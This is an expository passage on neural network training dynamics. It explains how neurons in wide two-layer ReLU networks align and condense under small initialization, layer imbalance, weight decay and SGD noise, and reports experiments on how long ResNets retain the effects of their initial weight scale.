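The phase diagram of Luo and colleagues shows where the change happens as the width grows. Let the output weights have a typical starting size of $\beta_1$ and the input weights $\beta_2$. The network can fit the data without turning its neurons if either of two quantities is large:

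- $m\beta_1\beta_2$, which is roughly the output that the starting weights can produce.
- $m\beta_2^2$, which is roughly the output if the output weights grow to the size of the input weights while the input weights stay almost fixed.

They proved that the relative change of the input weights is at most of order $\log m$ divided by whichever quantity is large. The condensed regime requires both quantities to tend to zero as a power of the width, which means $a+b>1$ and $b>\tfrac12$ when $\beta_1=m^{-a}$ and $\beta_2=m^{-b}$. Shrinking only the output layer is therefore not enough to reach this regime. With 10,000 neurons, $\beta_1=10^{-8}$ and $\beta_2=1$, the first quantity is $10^{-4}$, but the second is 10,000.

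To test the predicted border, they trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four points on a line and measured how the relative change of the input weights grew with width. The measured border was close to the predicted one, and networks trained on MNIST gave a similar result. They also examined the neurons' directions in networks with up to a million neurons trained on the four points. In the condensed region, the directions were more tightly clustered in wider networks, while on the border the clustering hardly changed with width.

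The MNIST plots could show only the projection of each neuron's direction onto one reference vector. This is a weaker test, because projections of random directions in 784 dimensions also cluster near zero.

### Unequal layers

The balance between the layers can also decide whether neurons turn in time. For an unbalanced neuron, the early equations become

$$\frac{d\hat v}{dt}=\frac{u}{\|v\|}\big[\nabla G(\hat v)-G(\hat v)\,\hat v\big],$$

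$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\big(|u|\,\|v\|\big)=s\,G(\hat v)\left(\frac{\|v\|}{|u|}+\frac{|u|}{\|v\|}\right).$$

If a neuron's input weights are ten times as large as its output weight, it turns a tenth as fast as a balanced neuron, but its output grows about five times as fast. It may therefore help fit the data before it has turned much. If the output weight is ten times as large as the input weights instead, the neuron turns ten times as fast as a balanced one, and its output again grows about five times as fast.

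Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied this effect by training wide ReLU networks on labels generated by a narrow one. When the overall scale of the initial weights was small, networks with larger output weights aligned closely with the narrow network's neurons, while networks with larger input weights did not. With 100-dimensional inputs, test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the output weights were larger. In other experiments, making earlier layers learn faster helped networks learn hierarchical data from fewer examples. It also shortened the time to grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

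The effect of an imbalance between input and output weights depends on the activation function. In a two-layer linear network with many neurons, a strong imbalance in either direction leads to lazy training. In a ReLU network with large output weights, small changes to the input weights can alter which examples activate a neuron, so the network can learn new features.

Large output weights speed up alignment, but fast alignment does not imply that a few directions will dominate. When a neuron's output weight is so large that it stays almost constant, its input weights grow linearly instead of exponentially, because their growth is no longer proportional to their size. If two neurons have rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the faster one's output becomes only 1.25 times as large as the slower one's, however small the input weights start.

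### Weight decay: few directions after the fit

Weight decay can align neurons with a few directions even when they did not align before the network fit the data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (October 2026) shows this with a 200-neuron network trained on four points on a line. The inputs were −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the targets were 2/15, 0, 0 and 2/15. The initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is large for this width. At each step, weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.9999.

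Training went through three stages:

1. By epoch 447, the error on the four points had reached its minimum, while the neurons' directions remained widely scattered.
2. Until about epoch 16,000, the neurons' contributions to the output, $|u_j|\,\|v_j\|$, shrank and then levelled off. The directions began to narrow but stayed dispersed.
3. By epoch 80,000, all the neurons that were active on any training point had gathered into tight groups.

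The error on new points fell only late in training, another case of grokking.

The decay rate explains the slow pace. Weight decay alone would have reduced each neuron's output by less than 9% by epoch 447, but by a factor of about 25 by epoch 16,000. The network can therefore fit the points long before weight decay has much effect.

Weight decay then creates a new competition between directions. It keeps pulling the output below the targets, so a small error remains after the fit. Let $H$ again be the alignment function with the remaining errors in place of the labels, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the decay. With this paper's definition of the loss, the contribution $A$ of a balanced neuron follows

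$$\frac{dA}{dt}=2A\,\big(2s\,H(\hat v)-\lambda\big).$$

At first the errors are tiny, so $H$ is small and every neuron shrinks. As the weights shrink, the network fits the data less closely, so the errors and $H$ grow. Eventually $2sH$ equals $\lambda$ in the best directions. Neurons there stop shrinking, while those in worse directions keep shrinking or turn toward the best ones. As in early alignment, a neuron's growth is proportional to its size and depends on its direction.

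This also explains why the last stage takes so long. Once $H=\lambda/2$ at its peak, the angles between nearby neurons shrink at a rate of about $\lambda$. With the experiment's settings, they shrink by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 epochs, or about 600-fold between epochs 16,000 and 80,000. The paper proves that nearby neurons gather exponentially fast if they start near a slowly moving peak of $H$ and stay active on the same examples. It does not prove that training always reaches such a state.

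Two comparison runs help separate the causes:

| Initial weights | Weight decay | Speed of the fit | Final directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Fast | Scattered |
| Large | Yes | Fast | Every active neuron in a tight group |
| Small | None | Slower | Two dominant groups, with some small active neurons scattered |

With large initial weights, the neurons gathered into a few directions only when weight decay was used. The runs in the last two rows both ended with two dominant groups, but the neurons gathered before the network fit the data in one run and afterwards in the other. Finding only a few directions at the end of training is therefore not evidence that early alignment produced them.

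Finished networks give limited evidence about early alignment. Xu and colleagues found that kernels in the last convolutional layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 had formed groups, much more than those in the first layer had, but one cannot tell from the final weights when the groups formed. They also report that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages this grouping. To attribute neurons' sharing a few directions to early alignment, one would have to record their directions before the loss falls and repeat the run without weight decay or dropout.

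The final directions may also differ from those of the target function. In further runs on targets with three bends, neurons gathered in more directions than needed to fit the target. In a small transformer, strong weight decay aligned rows of the attention weights and improved accuracy on combinations of symbols missing from the training data. The theory does not cover transformers, and the comparison used only one run with weight decay and one without.

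### Noise can preserve or erase early alignment

The effect of noise on a neuron's direction depends on whether the noise shrinks with the neuron's weights. When SGD samples one example at a time, the gradient of each neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight, and the gradient of its output weight is proportional to its input weights. The random changes to a tiny neuron's weights are therefore also tiny, and the neuron can keep its direction.

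*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* uses this fact in its proof that every neuron aligns when the target is linear. The proof groups the updates into blocks that are long enough for the sampling noise to average out and short enough that the weights hardly move. The errors must be small relative to each neuron's current size, because an error that is negligible for a large neuron could reverse a small one. Sampling noise therefore does not break the mechanism if the learning rate is small enough.

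The theorem of Liang and colleagues assumes a different kind of noise. Each update adds random numbers of the same typical size to every weight, which would quickly erase the direction of a neuron with a norm of $10^{-8}$. The theorem shows that the neurons still end up on a limited number of directions when the width goes to infinity, then the training time goes to infinity, and finally the noise goes to zero.

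For any fixed noise level, an infinitely wide network reaches the same final distribution of neurons from any reasonable starting distribution. With a noise level $T$, the density of neurons with weights $(u,v)$ is proportional to $e^{-\Psi(u,v)/T}$, where

$$\Psi(u,v)=\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,u\,\phi(v\cdot x_i)+\frac\lambda2\big(u^2+\|v\|^2\big).$$

As $T$ shrinks, the neurons concentrate where $\Psi$ is lowest. For a balanced neuron with contribution $A$, $\Psi=A(\lambda-sH)$. A neuron can therefore keep a nonzero size only where the pull of the remaining errors balances the decay. The same balance held in the four-point experiment, apart from a factor of two in the definition of the loss.

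The bound on the number of directions is loose. A line can split twenty points in general position in the plane in 382 ways, counting which side is positive, so the theorem allows up to 763 directions. Liang and colleagues also proved that no two final directions can have the same pattern of active, inactive and borderline training points. In their example with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the neurons visibly gathered on a few directions. Because the theorem describes a limit, it does not give the time a finite network would take to get there.

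### How long a network remembers its initial weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) measured how much the scale of the initial weights still affects image networks after training. The experiments trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 25 initialization scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and ten random seeds for each. With a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows how other training recipes changed the spread between the best and worst scales.

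| Training recipe, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmented images | 0.0 points |

Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 at the lowest learning rate left the spread almost unchanged. The paper explains this by arguing that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of time for forgetting. For plain SGD with batch size $b$ and learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$, it proposes

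$$\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2.$$

Longer training increases this sum about 17-fold, while a tenfold higher learning rate increases it 100-fold. The proposed measure is $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$ for weight decay and $\sum_k\eta_k$ for Adam. The curves for different batch sizes approximately coincided when plotted against these measures.

The two-layer equations show one way forgetting can happen. Gradient flow alone preserves the imbalance $u_j^2-\|v_j\|^2$, but weight decay multiplies it by $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

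The ResNets also had batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. Multiplying a kernel by $c$ then leaves the output unchanged but divides the kernel's gradient by $c$, so a step of SGD turns the kernel $c^2$ times less. The largest scale in the experiment was 25 times the smallest, so kernels at the largest scale turn 625 times more slowly under SGD. Adam's step size does not fall with the gradient, so under Adam they turn only 25 times more slowly. This probably explains part of the difference between the optimizers.

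The experiments measured test accuracy and the size of the weights, but not the directions of the kernels. A spread of zero means the initialization scale no longer affects accuracy, but the kernels could still have aligned along a few directions.
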